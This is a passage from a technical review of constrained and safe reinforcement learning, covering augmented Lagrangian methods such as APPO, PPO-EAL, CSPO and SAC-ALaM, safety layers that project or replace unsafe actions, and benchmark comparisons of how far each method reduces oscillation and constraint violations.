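In the first round of the example, this gives (2 − 0)/10 = 0.2, which is exact. A larger σ therefore reduces the harm from a wrong multiplier.

APPO uses this relationship to choose σ during training. With one constraint, it multiplies σ by a constant greater than 1 whenever the absolute value of max(e, −λ/σ) exceeds 1/σ. The update changes λ by σ·max(e, −λ/σ), so σ grows whenever λ is about to move by more than 1.

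A fixed threshold of 1 is awkward because λ has units of reward per unit of cost. Multiplying all rewards by 10 makes λ* ten times larger, and σ then grows far more often.

Sampling noise can also trigger the rule, and σ never shrinks. Suppose the two-action agent is already at p = 0.2 with λ = 2, and estimates its cost from batches of 1,000 actions. The standard error is about 0.0126, so at σ = 80 roughly a third of the batches would raise σ unnecessarily. Each increase lowers the threshold, which makes another unnecessary increase more likely.

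### PPO-EAL: a one-sided penalty

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *PPO-EAL*, simplify APPO by leaving out the slack variable. Their objective is

J(π) − λ·e − (σ/2)·max(0, e)²

and its effective multiplier is λ + σ·max(0, e). They update λ once per batch of data, whereas APPO's pseudocode updates it after every mini-batch. They also keep σ fixed.

Without the slack variable, the penalty provides no damping below the limit. In the small-step version of the two-action example with σ = 0.5, each swing is about 44% the size of the one before, compared with 20% for the two-sided form. Safe policies also tie again at the correct multiplier, λ = 2, where the objective is 0.4 for every p from 0 to 0.2.

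This tie is a counterexample to the paper's exactness theorem. Under the theorem, for a large enough σ and any λ near λ*, every feasible stationary point satisfies the first-order optimality conditions of the constrained problem. But p = 0.1 is feasible and stationary at λ = 2 for every σ, and it yields only half the available reward. The error in the proof is to rewrite the objective with a slack variable in the linear term, where PPO-EAL's objective has none. The algorithm can still leave p = 0.1, because λ falls while the policy is under the limit and p then rises.

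A second version of the method adds what Ding and colleagues call momentum:

λ ← max(0, λ + α·e + k_d·(J_C − previous J_C))

A term that adds changes in cost to λ acts as a proportional term, because those changes sum to the current cost, apart from a constant and the cutoff at zero. It provides damping on both sides of the limit, including the side where the penalty provides none.

The implementation differs from the theory in two other ways. The theorem needs a large σ, but in most experiments Ding and colleagues set σ equal to the multiplier's step size and describe it as a mild regularizer. The policy update as printed squares only the predicted change in cost and leaves out the old policy's violation, so it penalizes any predicted rise in cost, even for a policy far below the limit.

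### CSPO: scaling the penalty by the steepness of the cost

APPO changes σ in response to violations, whereas Belouadah and colleagues set it from the local shape of the cost. They argue that the right correction for a given excess cost depends on how steeply cost changes with the policy parameters. Where it changes steeply, a small step brings cost back under the limit and a large one overshoots, but the policy has to move further where cost is almost flat.

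Let v be the length of the cost gradient with respect to the policy parameters. On a straight-line approximation, the shortest step back to the limit has length e/v. CSPO turns this into a penalty:

(α/2)·w·max(0, e)², with w = 1/(v² + a small constant)

Here α is between 0 and 1. The method computes w at the start of each policy update and holds it fixed. The multiplier follows the plain update, so CSPO is an augmented Lagrangian with PPO-EAL's one-sided penalty and α·w in place of σ. Setting α to zero gives PPO-Lagrangian.

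The main benefit is that the correction does not depend on the units of cost. Suppose the risky action in the example costs 10 instead of 1 and the limit is 2 instead of 0.2. The violation and the gradient are both ten times larger, so a fixed σ pushes the policy back 100 times as hard. In CSPO, w is 100 times smaller, so the push stays the same. The correction does not adjust to the scale of rewards, so if rewards are ten times larger, it is ten times weaker relative to them.

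Belouadah and colleagues interpret α as the fraction of the violation that one correction removes. This holds for a gradient step of size 1, but actual training uses much smaller steps, so α mainly sets the strength of the correction relative to the reward. In the two-action example, the correction alone could never offset the reward, because the reward pushes p up at a rate of 2 and the correction pushes it down at α·(p − 0.2), which is at most 0.8. The multiplier has to supply the rest of the downward push, while the correction damps the swings. Each swing in the small-step example is about 23% the size of the previous one with α = 0.85, their setting for locomotion tasks, and about 62% with α = 0.3, their setting for navigation.

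The scaling relies on a good estimate of the cost gradient. A gradient close to zero makes w very large, and sparse costs make the estimate noisy, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation. Its implementation clips w and averages it over time.

Belouadah and colleagues prove that CSPO keeps the first-order solutions of the original problem and gets within ε of a stationary point in about 1/ε⁶ iterations. A stationary point can be a poor policy, as in the sigmoid version of the example with p = 0.001.

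### Lu and colleagues: a guarantee for the final policy

None of these PPO-based methods has a proof that its final policy is close to optimal, and a guarantee for a random mixture of policies does not apply to a single policy drawn from it. In the two-action run that alternated between one fully risky policy and four fully safe ones, the mixture meets the limit exactly, but a robot given a single policy drawn at random from the mixture has a one-in-five chance of always taking the risky action.

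Lu and colleagues use the augmented Lagrangian to prove a guarantee for the last iterate. In round t, their method searches for a policy whose augmented objective is within about 1/t² of the maximum, then moves λ halfway to the effective multiplier. In the example with σ = 10, this gives p = 0.4, 0.3, 0.25 and 0.225, so the violation halves each round.

The augmented objective isn't concave in the policy, so maximizing it could be hard. The proof therefore describes policies by their visit frequencies, as the strong-duality proof did. Return and excess cost are linear in these frequencies, and subtracting the square of a linear function leaves a concave function. Each round is then a concave problem, for which classical convergence results exist. Every achievable set of frequencies also corresponds to a policy that chooses its actions at random, so the solution is a single policy rather than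 a mixture of policies.

The square matters for the last iterate because it prevents unsafe policies from being optimal at λ*. By strong duality, no policy's plain Lagrangian at λ* exceeds the best feasible reward, but unsafe policies may equal it. The augmented objective also subtracts (σ/2)·(e + z)², which is positive for every unsafe policy, so only the best feasible policies reach the maximum.

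The method needs about 1/ε² rounds to bring both the loss in reward and the violation down to ε. Within each round, Lu and colleagues use projected Q-ascent, which raises the probabilities of actions with high long-run value in each state, then adjusts the probabilities to sum to 1. The value counts reward minus the effective multiplier times cost. Because this multiplier changes with the policy, standard proofs for a fixed reward don't apply, but Lu and colleagues show that the error still falls in inverse proportion to the number of steps. Reaching an accuracy of 1/t² in round t therefore takes about t² steps, and T rounds take about T³ steps in total. With T around 1/ε², the total is about 1/ε⁶.

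Ni and Kamgarpour's barrier method and the quadratic penalty of Wolf and colleagues have the same exponent, but those rates count samples or episodes. Lu and colleagues count exact gradient evaluations, so their rate leaves out the data needed to estimate gradients. For problems small enough to store in a table, they cite a faster, earlier last-iterate method that needs only about log(1/ε) steps, but they argue that the augmented Lagrangian also works with more general policies and with ordinary algorithms such as PPO.

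The assumptions are demanding. Every state must have a positive probability of being the starting state, and the error bound grows at least with the inverse square of the smallest such probability. With 1,000 states, the smallest probability is at most 0.001, which contributes a factor of at least a million. A robot that always starts in the same position violates the assumption.

The second theorem covers log-linear policies, which compute action probabilities from a weighted sum of given features. It gives the same 1/ε⁶ rate, but only if the features can represent each ideal update with an error of order ε¹⁶. For ε = 0.1, this error is around 10⁻¹⁶, so the features have to be almost perfect. Lu and colleagues name both dependences on ε as the main limitation of their theory. They also run the method with neural networks, but no theorem covers that case.

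### SAC-ALaM: one multiplier for every state

A single multiplier gives cost the same weight in every state, although a constraint can be easy to satisfy in one state and hard in another. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* requires safety from every starting state x and gives each one its own multiplier λ(x), computed by a neural network as in Feasible Actor-Critic. The constraint is F(x) ≤ 0, where F(x) is the expected discounted cost from x onward, which means that no step may be unsafe.

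Training usually moves such a network's weights in the direction that raises λ(x) where F(x) is too high. The paper argues that this causes worse oscillation than a single multiplier. An update meant for one state also changes the multipliers of similar states, so safe states near a hazard can get high multipliers. And when the policy stops visiting a dangerous region, the network can lose the multipliers it had learned there.

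SAC-ALaM therefore separates the multiplier update from the network. It first calculates a target for each sampled state,

max(0, λ(x) + σ·F(x))

which is the classical augmented Lagrangian update applied to each state. It then fits the network to these targets by least squares, in several small steps. The policy trains with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that reuses stored experience, on an objective that contains the same quadratic penalty for each state. The rule for raising σ resembles APPO's but has an upper bound, which prevents the runaway growth that noise could otherwise cause.

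Because F(x) is never negative, the target is never below the current multiplier. With exact estimates, λ(x) can only rise, like the multiplier in Li and colleagues' method. It can fall only through errors in F or in the network's fit.

The paper proves that the multipliers converge and that any limit of the policies is globally optimal. The proof assumes that optimization is exact in every round, that the return is concave in the policy, and that F(x) is convex in the policy. The policies are deterministic, so averaging two of them means averaging their actions.

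This rules out problems such as steering a robot around an obstacle straight ahead. Steering left and steering right are both safe, so F is zero for each. If F were convex, it would also be at most zero for the average of the two policies, but that average drives straight into the obstacle. The same objection applies to any other safety function that is at most zero exactly when the policy is safe. Concavity of the return can also fail, for example when the goal is behind the obstacle, because both detours reach it but their average does not.

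Using visit frequencies would avoid this problem, because averaging the frequencies of the two detours is equivalent to choosing one by coin flip, which is safe. The paper acknowledges that other work gets convexity this way, but says the approach is hard to extend to infinitely many constraints, so it assumes convexity in the policy instead. The convergence theorem therefore does not cover ordinary obstacle avoidance, one of the main reasons to want a separate limit in every state.

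## The case for correcting each action with a safety layer

A multiplier, even a separate one for every state, discourages unsafe actions during training, but the agent can still take them. Advocates of safety layers want to correct each unsafe action before it reaches the environment.

*Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) aims to keep machines within their limits at every step, during training as well as after it. Its examples are a data center that must stay below certain temperatures and a robot that must not exceed certain joint angles. A limit on average cost is little use in these cases because it lets good cooling in one hour offset overheating in another. A penalty in the reward doesn't help early in training either, because the agent has to break the limit many times before the penalty changes its behavior.

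Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, add that limits on total cost work badly when the acceptable cost is zero. They set the cost limit d to 0 for PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO on a task where a cart balances a pole. All three failed to improve the policy and still incurred cost.

### A linear model and a one-line correction

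The layer of Dalal and colleagues works with safety signals, which are measured quantities such as a temperature or the closeness of a wall. Each signal has an upper limit C. If its current value is c, the model predicts its value after action a as

c + g(s)·a

where the vector g(s) gives the sensitivity of the signal to each component of the action in state s. A neural network with ten hidden units computes g, so the prediction is linear in the action but not in the state. Dalal and colleagues train this network before reinforcement learning begins, on single steps from 1,000 episodes of random actions. When they instead held one random action for a whole episode, the predictions became more accurate but the layer worked less well, so varied data mattered more than a low prediction error.

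At every step, the layer takes the policy's proposal a₀ and solves a quadratic program:

minimize ½·|a − a₀|² subject to cᵢ + gᵢ·a ≤ Cᵢ for every signal i

This usually takes an iterative solver. If at most one constraint is active at the solution, though, a formula is enough:

λᵢ = max(0, (cᵢ + gᵢ·a₀ − Cᵢ) / (gᵢ·gᵢ))

a = a₀ − λ·g, for the signal with the largest λ

Suppose the action has two components, the sensitivity is g = (1, 2), the signal is at 0.3 and its limit is 0.5. The policy proposes (0.4, 0.3). The predicted signal is 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.3, which is 0.8 over the limit. Since g·g = 5, λ is 0.8/5 = 0.16, and the corrected action is

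(0.4, 0.3) − 0.16·(1, 2) = (0.24, −0.02)

The predicted signal is now 0.3 + 0.24 − 0.04 = 0.5, which is the limit. The second component changes twice as much as the first because the signal is twice as sensitive to it.

When a proposed action breaks several limits at once, choosing the signal with the largest λ can correct for the wrong one, because λ depends on each signal's units. Suppose a one-dimensional action must satisfy 10a ≤ 2 and a ≤ 0.5, and the policy proposes a = 1. The closest safe action is 0.2, where only the first limit is active. But λ is 0.08 for the first limit and 0.5 for the second, so the layer corrects for the second, returns 0.5 and breaks the first. Choosing the largest λ·|g|, which is the distance the action has to move, would avoid this. The flaw probably made little difference in the 2018 experiments, where every signal measured the distance to a boundary.

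### The 2018 experiments

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks. In two, the agent set the velocity of a ball that chased a moving target inside an interval or a cube. In the other two, it fired the thrusters of a spaceship that had to reach a target without touching the walls of a corridor or a diamond-shaped arena. An episode ended as soon as the ball or the ship crossed a boundary. To allow for inertia, the layer began correcting actions 0.1 from the boundary for the ball and 0.05 for the ship, in spaces about 1 wide.

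Dalal and colleagues added the safety layer to DDPG and compared it with two baselines. One was DDPG alone, and the other was DDPG with a penalty near the boundaries, using the best of six widths for the penalized zone. After each training episode, they ran an evaluation episode and counted violations. Agents with the layer had no violations in any of ten runs on any of the four tasks. With the penalty instead, a significant share of episodes ended in a violation at every width, and the best width differed from task to task. The layer also sped up learning, because episodes no longer ended early. On the spaceship tasks, only the agents with the layer learned to reach the target.

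These results established the method, but neither baseline adjusted its penalty during training, so the experiments don't compare safety layers with Lagrangian methods. The count of zero violations also excludes the random episodes used to train the model, some of which could end by crossing a limit. Dalal and colleagues assume that a real plant would have a cautious backup controller to take over at such moments.

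### What a per-step correction can promise

The layer's multiplier of 0.16 applies to only one step. At the next step, the layer computes a new multiplier from the new state and the new proposed action. It keeps no running sum that could lag behind the cost, so the oscillation seen in the plain Lagrangian method does not arise.

In exchange, the layer limits each signal at each step rather than the expected total cost. A cost of 0.04 at every step satisfies a per-step limit of 0.05, but over 1,000 steps it adds up to 40, above the usual benchmark limit of 25. A per-step limit also cannot control how often the policy takes an action. In the two-action example, the constraint allows the risky action a fifth of the time, but each risky action has a cost of 1, so a per-step limit below 1 blocks all of them and a higher one blocks none.

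The bound also depends on the model's accuracy. If the true sensitivity in the worked example were (2, 2) instead of (1, 2), the corrected action would take the signal to 0.74, almost 50% over the limit. And because the model predicts only one step ahead, the safety layer can respond too late to danger that builds up slowly. A spaceship moving fast toward a wall may need several steps to brake, and by the time the model predicts a violation at the next step, there may be no safe action left. Dalal and colleagues rely on the margin before the boundary to prevent this, and restrict their claims to physical systems where actions have fairly short-term consequences.

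### How projection disturbs learning

In the worked example, the layer returns (0.24, −0.02) for every proposal of the form (0.24, −0.02) + k·(1, 2) with k > 0, such as (0.74, 0.98). These proposals therefore all lead to the same next state and reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing.

Aliasing removes information needed to improve the policy. Suppose the best action in this state is (0.14, −0.22), well inside the safe set. To reach it from the executed action, the agent has to move straight back along (1, 2). But a small change to the proposal in that direction doesn't change the executed action, so the gradient is zero and the policy keeps proposing (0.4, 0.3). If the best action were also further along the boundary, the proposal would move parallel to the boundary without getting any safer.

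Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways of building projection into training. The first treats projection as part of the environment, so the learning algorithm is unchanged and the critic (the network that estimates an action's long-run value) scores the proposed action. The second treats projection as part of the policy, so the critic scores the executed action and the gradient passes back through the projection to the proposed action.

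They prove that the best achievable value is the same either way, because the same proposal leads to the same corrected action and the same outcome. For algorithms such as A2C, which use random policies and a critic that scores only states, the training updates are also identical. The updates differ for deterministic policies, as in TD3.

With projection in the environment, a perfect critic would be flat along (1, 2) beyond the boundary. A real critic is imperfect, and its errors can leave some slope for the policy to follow. With projection in the policy, the loss is certain. The derivative of the corrected action with respect to the proposal is the matrix

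I − g·gᵀ/(g·g), with rows (0.8, −0.4) and (−0.4, 0.2)

which turns any change along (1, 2) into zero. At a corner of the safe set, where two constraints are active, a two-dimensional action loses its gradient completely.

All the remedies penalize the distance between the proposed and corrected actions. In the example, the squared distance is 0.128, and its gradient with respect to the proposal is (0.32, 0.64), which points along the missing direction. When projection is in the environment, the usual remedy subtracts w times this squared distance from the reward. When it is in the policy, researchers have usually added the squared distance to the training loss. This added term brings proposals back to the boundary but no further, and it ignores later corrections. Markgraf and colleagues instead propose a penalty critic, a second network that estimates all the future distance penalties resulting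 from a proposal. Its gradient does not pass through the projection.

These remedies were tested with TD3 on four tasks: balancing a pendulum, balancing a quadrotor, steering around obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. The table gives average returns over seven training runs, using the best of four values of w for each remedy. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Task | Environment: plain | Environment: reward penalty | Policy: plain | Policy: distance loss | Policy: penalty critic |
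|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, projection in the policy did clearly worse on three of the four tasks, partly because some runs never converged. Both of its remedies, the penalty critic and the distance loss, helped on every task. The penalty critic did better where good actions lie inside the safe set, and the distance loss did better among obstacles, where the shortest path runs along the edge of the safe set. The reward penalty was less reliable. On the pendulum and the building, every value of w gave a worse average return than no penalty. Picking the best w afterwards also makes all three remedies look better than they are, and results varied widely between runs.

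The quadrotor runs show how dependent a policy can become on the safety layer. With plain projection in the environment, the trained policy still needed corrections on about 194 of the roughly 200 steps in each episode. A reward penalty with w = 2 cut this to 46. With A2C on the pendulum, the average return rose from −177 to about −25 with the best reward penalty and to −7 with the distance loss. On the obstacle task, however, every remedy made A2C slightly worse.

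Training with projection in the policy took 3 to 12 times as long, because each update has to differentiate through an optimization problem. Markgraf and colleagues consider plain projection in the environment a strong baseline, especially where a penalty weight is hard to choose. They recommend the improved versions of projection in the policy when the gain justifies the computing time.

### Replacing or masking actions instead

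A learned layer can be wrong about which actions are safe. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, study methods that verify each action with a known model of the system and known bounds on its disturbances. An action passes only if every state it could lead to is safe and still has a safe action available. They distinguish three ways to use such a check:

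- Action projection executes the nearest verified action.
- Action replacement executes some other verified action, such as a random one or the output of a backup controller.
- Action masking lets the policy choose only among verified actions in the first place.

They compared action replacement, projection and masking on a pendulum and a simplified quadrotor, with ten seeds for each of five learning setups (TD3, SAC, DQN and two forms of PPO). The verified methods never broke a safety constraint, but the unprotected algorithms did, even after converging. On the quadrotor, replacement with a random safe action earned more reward on average than projection or masking and intervened much less often.

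Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection for three reasons. Small numerical errors can make the optimization problem infeasible, so the agent still needs a fallback, such as an earlier solution or a backup controller. Projection also intervened more often and was more complex to implement. They attribute part of these problems to projection executing actions on the border of the safe set, which often leaves a smaller safe set at the next step. A few unsafe proposals in a row can shrink the set to almost nothing.

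For continuous actions, they prefer to replace an unsafe action with one from a backup controller and to apply a reward penalty whenever the check intervenes. Even a constant penalty improved training. Masking worked well with discrete actions. They would still consider projection for a system that already has a control barrier function, which turns limits on the state into limits on the action, or a model predictive controller, which plans several steps ahead.

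The numerical objection applies to any projection that needs a solver. It does not apply to the closed formula of Dalal and colleagues, which always returns an action but doesn't guarantee that it is safe. The ranking by reward is less certain to carry over to other tasks. In both benchmarks, the agent must stay near a balance point, which is also the safest place, so a random safe action lowers the reward only slightly. Projection should compare better in a task like steering around obstacles, where the best safe action is often on the border of the safe set. Krasowski and colleagues call for tests on more complex tasks.

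### The Unrolling Safety Layer

Zhang and colleagues attribute the original layer's weaknesses to its linear model and one-step horizon. Their Unrolling Safety Layer (USL) replaces both, and trains the policy to propose good actions so that the layer has less to correct. One critic, Q(s, a), estimates the discounted reward that follows from an action, and a second, Q_C(s, a), estimates the discounted cost.

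In the first stage, the policy learns to propose the action a₀ that maximizes

Q(s, a₀) − κ·max(0, Q_C(s, a₀) − δ)

with κ = 5 and δ = 0.1. This is P3O's exact penalty, applied in each state instead of to the average cost. In the second stage, if the predicted cost of the proposal is above δ, the layer moves the action step by step in the direction that lowers Q_C fastest. Each step changes no component by more than 0.05, and the layer takes at most 20 steps, enough to bring a component from its maximum of 1 down to 0. Usually five were enough.

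Because Q_C includes future costs, the layer can react long before a collision. With a discount factor of 0.99, a certain collision as far as 229 steps ahead puts Q_C above the limit of 0.1. The limit allows more risk when the danger is uncertain, since a 10% chance of an immediate collision with no later cost only just reaches it. USL also avoids the vanishing gradient of projection, because the policy trains on its own uncorrected proposal and the penalty provides a gradient when that proposal is unsafe. But the corrected action is not necessarily the nearest safe one, and the correction steps may not reach a safe action. Zhang and colleagues aim for a safe final policy and accept some violations during training.

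They compared USL with other methods built on TD3, over five seeds. Feasible Actor-Critic is the method that learns a multiplier for every state. The figures are the percentage of unsafe steps by the trained policies:

| Task | TD3 alone | Original safety layer | Lagrangian | Feasible Actor-Critic | USL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant with a speed limit | 95.3 | 12.7 | 27.2 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Cart and pole | 12.9 | 7.0 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
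| Quadrotor path | 48.4 | 18.8 | 5.8 | 6.3 | 0.2 |
| Robot arm pushing a cube | 12.6 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 0.2 |
| Driving | 3.8 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

USL was the safest on four of these five tasks, and its reward was close to the best of the constrained methods on most of them. The original layer reduced violations on every task but came far from the zero violations reported in 2018. The test was hard for it because every cost was either 0 or 1. A linear model can learn from a signal that changes gradually, such as the distance to a wall, but it has almost nothing to learn from when the signal stays at 0 until the collision.

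Both stages of USL, the penalty and the correction, contribute to its performance. On the speed-limit task, 5.1% of steps were unsafe with the penalty alone and 38.9% with the correction alone, compared with 0.6% with both. The correction can do little when the proposed action is far from safe. On the quadrotor task, the correction alone was nearly as safe as the penalty alone but earned a reward of 212, compared with 242 for the full method. Because of the extra steps, USL takes about five times as long as TD3 to make each decision, but it can still make 400 decisions per second.

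Safety layers did less well in an independent benchmark, *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023), which built eight algorithms on the same TRPO base and set the target cost to zero. On average over four representative tests, the Lagrangian-type methods were the safest, followed by CPO and its relatives, with the original layer and USL last. (In their opening summary, Zhao and colleagues rank the two layers above CPO and the Lagrangian methods for cost reduction, which contradicts this comparison.) Their version of USL, as they describe it, has only the gradient correction. If they did leave out the exact penalty, the poor result is what we would expect from Zhang and colleagues' own experiment.

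The results depended heavily on the type of robot. The linear model kept costs low on a drone and a three-joint arm, but costs rose sharply on the four-legged ant, whose movements are much less linear. On the arms, the Lagrangian-type methods had difficulty earning reward, while the safety layers did well on both reward and cost.

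## Do the alternatives stop the oscillation?

"Oscillation" can mean swings in the multiplier, swings in the measured cost, or repeated violations of the limit during training. Papers often don't distinguish between these, but each can occur without the others. In the two-action example, the quadratic penalty with σ = 10 settles at p = 0.4, which is steady but twice the limit. A policy that drifts between p = 0.1 and p = 0.18 swings a lot but never exceeds the limit. When Stooke and colleagues gave the plain method a fast multiplier, the swings moved from the cost to λ.

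Log barriers, exact penalties and Dalal's safety layer have no learned multiplier, so they can't show the first kind of swing, but they may still show the other two.

### Violations without a multiplier

IPO's cost finished above the limit on several tasks in two studies, although its log barrier should make it settle below. Belouadah and colleagues ran IPO as a baseline on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25. Its average cost over the last 100 of 500 training epochs exceeded the limit on eight of them, ranging from 25.6 on Swimmer to 34.7 on CarButton. Dai and colleagues had earlier found that IPO failed to control the cost on some navigation tasks, finishing at 60.5 on CarButton with the same limit.

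P3O, the exact-penalty method, has a mixed record. It finished within the limit on all eight tasks that Dai and colleagues tried. But in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced SAC-ALaM, P3O had trouble meeting the constraint even on the easier goal tasks. Those runs lasted four million steps, which may be too short for a method that can't reuse old data.

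Zhao and colleagues, who were not promoting any of the methods below, compared several families in the GUARD benchmark. The table gives the cost rate over the whole of training, per 1,000 steps, for three robots that had to reach goals among eight obstacles:

| Robot | No constraint | Plain Lagrangian | IPO | Original safety layer | USL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 7.3 | 3.4 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
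| Walker | 11.2 | 5.4 | 8.0 | 14.7 | 10.5 |
| Three-joint arm | 34.8 | 5.8 | 16.0 | 17.4 | 22.3 |

The plain Lagrangian method had a lower cost rate than the barrier method and both safety layers on every robot. On the walker, the original safety layer did worse than no protection.

This is good evidence about violations, but it doesn't test oscillation. Cost can't drop below GUARD's target of zero, so λ can rise but never fall. The plain method therefore becomes more and more cautious instead of going through its usual cycle.

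### APPO's traces on Ant Run

Dai and colleagues plotted return, cost and multiplier side by side, so readers can tell the three kinds of oscillation apart. In their Ant Run task, a four-legged robot must run on a flat surface at no more than half the speed of an unconstrained PPO agent, which gives a cost limit of about 103. They trained four methods for 500 epochs, each with a fixed step size for the multiplier.

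Under the plain method, λ lagged visibly behind the cost, so it was too small while the cost was climbing and too large after the cost had come down. PID control shortened the lag and reduced the swings without removing them. FOCOPS, which caps its multiplier, stopped swinging after about epoch 200, though Dai and colleagues argue that the cap makes the constraint harder to satisfy. APPO settled closest to the limit and swung least. The plain method also oscillated when Dai and colleagues repeated its comparison with APPO at limits of 60 and 140.

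All four methods ended within the limit. In the main results for this task, the final cost was 102.2 for APPO, 100.8 for PID, 100.0 for FOCOPS and 80.9 for the plain method. The plain method's reward was only 6% below APPO's. Dai and colleagues call Ant Run a toy task, and nearly every method reaches a safe policy on it, so the traces show only how the methods differ in getting there. They also come from a single set of runs.

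### Lu and colleagues' cliff world

Lu and colleagues used a cliff world with 21 states and four actions, which is small enough to compute the best policy exactly. Each episode starts in a random state. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, falling off the cliff incurs a cost of 1, and the discounted expected cost may not exceed 0.17.

With a standard primal-dual method, both reward and constraint violation kept oscillating. The augmented Lagrangian converged smoothly to the best policy, with no final violation. This agrees with the theory, and the experiment used no neural networks, which rules out many other explanations.

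But two rival primal-dual methods also converged without noticeable oscillation. They regularize the problem, typically by rewarding randomness in the policy and penalizing the squared multiplier. A third rival, ReLOAD, oscillated rapidly at first and then settled, and a fourth never reached the best policy.

The two-action example shows what the penalty on the multiplier does. It changes the multiplier's equation to

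dλ/dt = p − 0.2 − τ·λ

where τ is the strength of the penalty. This adds friction τ to the spring equation, but it also moves the resting point to p = 0.2 + 2τ. With τ = 0.05, the policy comes to rest at 0.3, half as much again as the limit allows, and the friction is still weak. An augmented Lagrangian gets its friction without moving the resting point.

The advantage over the plain method shrank when Lu and colleagues replaced the table of probabilities with a log-linear policy. The augmented Lagrangian still converged reliably and the regularized method did poorly, but PPO-Lagrangian did about as well as the augmented Lagrangian. Tuning may explain part of PPO-Lagrangian's success, since its search covered 375 combinations of step sizes and clipping, compared with 25 for the augmented Lagrangian.

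They also trained neural networks on three running tasks with a cost limit of 25. Their most stable method combined the augmented Lagrangian with SPMA, a newer policy optimizer than PPO. It stayed closest to the limit and oscillated least. Because the optimizer changed too, the fairer comparison is between the two versions built on PPO. The table shows how far the final policies were from the limit, with negative numbers meaning safe:

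| Task | Augmented, PPO: mean | worst | Plain, PPO: mean | worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | +2.4 | +12.7 | −5.0 | −2.3 |
| HalfCheetah | −7.1 | −3.8 | −7.7 | −3.2 |
| Hopper | −9.9 | −2.9 | −6.6 | +7.7 |

Neither method is clearly safer. Lu and colleagues also removed from the baselines the kind of rescaling by λ that Stooke and colleagues use, for consistency with their own method. Removing it could make the plain method look less stable than it is in ordinary use.

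### SAC-ALaM and a multiplier for every state

The SAC-ALaM experiments cover eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds each. All the Lagrangian methods build on soft actor-critic, so differences between them should come from how they handle the constraint.

The plain Lagrangian method oscillated strongly, both with a single multiplier and with a network that outputs a multiplier for each state. PID control and an APPO-style augmented Lagrangian reduced the oscillation but often ended with lower returns. SAC-ALaM trained steadily, with high returns and low costs, and performed best on average across the tasks. On the button tasks, the plain method with a single multiplier badly violated the constraint, while PID control and the plain multiplier network produced overly cautious policies.

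When the researchers kept the quadratic penalty but trained the multiplier network with ordinary gradient steps instead of fitting it to calculated targets, training oscillated more, and both return and safety got worse. So a quadratic penalty alone does not give the full benefit when a network supplies the multipliers.

In theory, SAC-ALaM's multipliers can only rise, which alone would prevent λ from cycling. The experiments, however, relax the constraint to allow an expected discounted cost of 0.1 from each state. Multipliers can then fall wherever the estimated cost is below 0.1, so a one-way update does not explain the steady training.

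The researchers also mapped the learned multipliers at different speeds. On the goal task, when the robot moved faster, the multipliers were higher around the obstacles, where it would need to start braking, and lower inside them, because it would leave sooner. The plain network's multipliers barely differed between safe and dangerous areas, and at high speed they were high almost everywhere, so a multiplier can be badly wrong even when it isn't oscillating.

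*How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) compares the plain and augmented Lagrangians for diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random one. With the augmented Lagrangian, the multipliers were steadier and the policy reached the safety threshold much faster. These multipliers ended at zero, which suggests that the safety constraint was no longer binding.

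### How long each violation lasts

Most of these comparisons rely on the reader's eye. Belouadah and colleagues instead measured recovery from violations, counting an epoch of 20,000 steps as a violation if its average cost was over the limit. They used three measures:

- Violation frequency is the share of epochs over the limit, leaving out the first 30% of training.
- Time to safety is the number of epochs from the start of a violation until cost is back within the limit.
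- Reward preservation is the return after recovery divided by the return before it.

They compared CSPO with five other methods, all of which learn multipliers. The table shows four of the six, averaged over seeds:

| Task | Time to safety: CSPO | Plain | APPO | PID | Violations: CSPO | Plain | APPO | PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 3.1 | 7.1 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 66 | 112 | 116 | 144 |
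| PointButton | 3.7 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 104 | 83 | 145 | 125 |
| CarGoal | 4.2 | 7.2 | 4.4 | 6.1 | 117 | 141 | 135 | 148 |
| CarButton | 4.5 | 11.8 | 5.0 | 12.3 | 116 | 214 | 142 | 108 |
| Ant | 5.2 | 14.0 | 4.6 | 8.9 | 123 | 122 | 139 | 135 |
| Humanoid | 4.9 | 9.7 | 4.2 | 6.5 | 101 | 140 | 135 | 124 |
| HalfCheetah | 8.2 | 26.3 | 3.2 | 9.3 | 40 | 110 | 84 | 118 |
| Hopper | 2.3 | 20.7 | 3.0 | 9.5 | 13 | 83 | 129 | 114 |
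| Swimmer | 4.4 | 8.7 | 5.2 | 12.8 | 20 | 28 | 25 | 116 |

CSPO recovered faster than the plain method and PID on every task, and APPO was faster still on Ant, Humanoid and HalfCheetah. But faster recovery did not always mean fewer violations. On Ant, CSPO and the plain method spent almost the same number of epochs over the limit. Dividing that number by each method's time to safety suggests about 24 short violations for CSPO and about 9 long ones for the plain method. PID recovered faster than the plain method on seven tasks, but it also had more violations than the plain method on seven.

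The likely reason is that when a method holds the true cost exactly at the limit, sampling noise will often push the measured cost above it. Suppose the two-action policy stays fixed at p = 0.2 and its cost is estimated from batches of 1,000 actions. About half the estimates will be above the limit, even though the policy isn't oscillating. Reducing this to one in twenty would require the policy to stay at p = 0.18 and give up a tenth of its reward.

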